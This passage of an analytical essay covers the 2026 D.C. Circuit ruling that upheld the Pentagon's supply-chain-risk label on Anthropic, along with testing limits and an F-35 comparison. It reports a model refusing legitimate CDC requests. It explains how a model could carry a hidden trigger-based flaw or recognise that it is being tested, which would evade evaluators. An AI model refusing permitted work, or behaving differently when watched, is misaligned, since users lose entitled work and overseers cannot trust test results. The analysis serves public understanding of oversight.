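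Katsas wrote the majority opinion when the court ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law in this case, a 2018 act on supply-chain security, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and does not mention an adversary. The majority took "manipulate" to mean just arranging or controlling something with skill, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. Under that definition, a company's motives are irrelevant.

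The majority's central finding was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority held that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude, and the removal was apparently unfinished more than three weeks after the 180-day period ended.

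| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone manipulating a product so that it denies a function |
| Whether motive matters | Yes | No |
| What the Pentagon had reason to fear | No sabotage it could give grounds for | New versions trained to refuse authorised work |
| Why it excluded Anthropic | The company's public criticism | The company's refusal of a contract term |
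| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict less than the outcomes suggest. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied, and did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Neither court found that the company was likely to sabotage Claude in secret. They disagree about the Pentagon's motive, and Lin's evidence on that seems stronger for the breadth of the punishment than for the decision to change supplier. A dispute over one contract term would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude for itself, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop buying Claude even for work unconnected with the military.

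Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". She thought Congress had written the 2018 law against "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and that a contractor openly enforcing its terms was not committing such acts. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the ruling discourages other suppliers from proposing limits on autonomous weapons.

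On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

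### How much testing can rule out

Lin relied on the Pentagon's tests partly because the government gave her no evidence that they were inadequate. That is a sound way to decide a lawsuit, but it does not show that the tests would catch everything.

Tests are good at finding behaviour that occurs fairly often. If a new model refuses one in a thousand requests of a certain kind, 3,000 independent tests have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one refusal. Open refusals, the D.C. majority's main concern, are therefore the easiest problem to detect. The Pentagon can test the new version on its intended jobs and keep the old version for a while if the new one refuses.

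The one real case of refusal on record came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government to fix it. Nothing suggests that anyone planned the refusals, but they show that training can lead a model to refuse legitimate government work.

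Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Someone who controls a model's training could teach it to give bad advice only when a particular place name appears, and testers could try a million prompts without that name and never see the bad advice. Testers also cannot find the flaw by reading the program, because nobody can fully interpret what a large model has learned. The hidden loyalties discussed earlier in connection with coups are hard to find for the same reasons.

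A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported signs of this in their own models. If a model can tell a test from a war, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave in war, though recognising a test does not show that it is concealing a plan. Testers can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by making tests more realistic and examining the model's internal workings.

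Michael's claim that Claude might contain hidden biases is therefore hard to refute, but the same claim about any other company's model would be just as hard to refute. Anthropic's openness about its limits is, if anything, mild evidence against a secret plan to sabotage the Pentagon, because a company with such a plan would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

### Another supplier for the same work

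The best-supported fear in the record is that Claude or Anthropic might refuse a request. Hegseth complained of a supplier's veto before the designation and again when he announced it. The evidence that officials feared secret sabotage is much weaker. That fear first appears in Michael's memorandum, three days after Hegseth announced the designation, and the officials who expressed it kept trying to buy Claude.

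Neither fear led to less automation. The order required Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products, but nothing in Lin's account suggests that people were to take over Claude's work. Hegseth promised a transition to "a better and more patriotic service", and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

Distrust of one supplier returns work to people only if every other supplier's machine is worse than people at the work. In the invented figures from the first section, people had an expected loss of 35 and the machine 25, of which 5 came from failing to act and 20 from acting wrongly. Suppose officials come to believe there is a 20 percent chance that the machine's maker will make it refuse in wartime. Its probability of failing to act rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and its expected loss rises to 24 + 20 = 44, so people are now the better choice. But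 a rival's machine that carries no such risk, and is a quarter more likely to act wrongly, has an expected loss of 5 + 25 = 30, so officials would do better to change supplier than to return the work to people.

Switching suppliers removes only the risks specific to Anthropic. The new supplier's model is also a black box, and the supplier also trains each new version. By signing the "any lawful use" clause, it has promised only not to object to lawful uses. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that the main issue with Anthropic was trust, and cited the prospect of "new red lines". Another company could also draw red lines later, go bankrupt or change owners.

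Anthropic, the supplier, wanted to restrict automation. Amodei feared that Claude would malfunction and make lethal mistakes if it acted without people. The Pentagon feared that a machine would not do as it was told, so it insisted on removing the contractual limit that would have kept people involved. Fear of a disloyal system therefore pushed towards more freedom to automate. In terms of the always/never problem, Anthropic was guarding against wrongful use and the Pentagon against failure to act. The practical effect on weapons may be small, since Directive 3000.09 still applies and Lin mentions no particular autonomous weapon in the ruling for which the Pentagon wanted Claude.

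### The F-35 and its updates

American allies had a similar worry about the United States a year earlier. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also ground the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many of their air forces depend on. Rumours spread of a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the aircraft remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that such a switch exists, and officials in Belgium and Switzerland also said foreign operators could fly the aircraft without American permission.

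No evidence of a kill switch in the F-35 has emerged, but Washington would hardly need one. The aircraft relies on American software updates, on spare parts from a shared supply chain, and on data files that help it recognise enemy radars, most of which American facilities produce or update. An air force cut off from all this could keep flying for a time, but with fewer working aircraft each month and increasingly outdated information about the enemy. A buyer may fully control the version it has and still depend on the supplier for the next one. In the Anthropic case, Katsas likewise turned from the question of switches to that of updates.

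Buyers reacted differently. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s and had not finished it by the end of 2025. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason for caution about buying the aircraft. Spain, which had not ordered any, decided in August to stay with European fighters, but it also had an industrial reason because it helps build the Eurofighter. Britain and Belgium chose to buy more F-35s that year.

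In Denmark, which was resisting Trump's demands for Greenland, the chairman of parliament's defence committee said in March that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35, but in October the government announced that it would buy 16 more. Replacing a fighter fleet takes many years and a lot of money, whereas the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to replace Claude. None of these governments responded by changing how much of the flying or fighting the aircraft's computers do.
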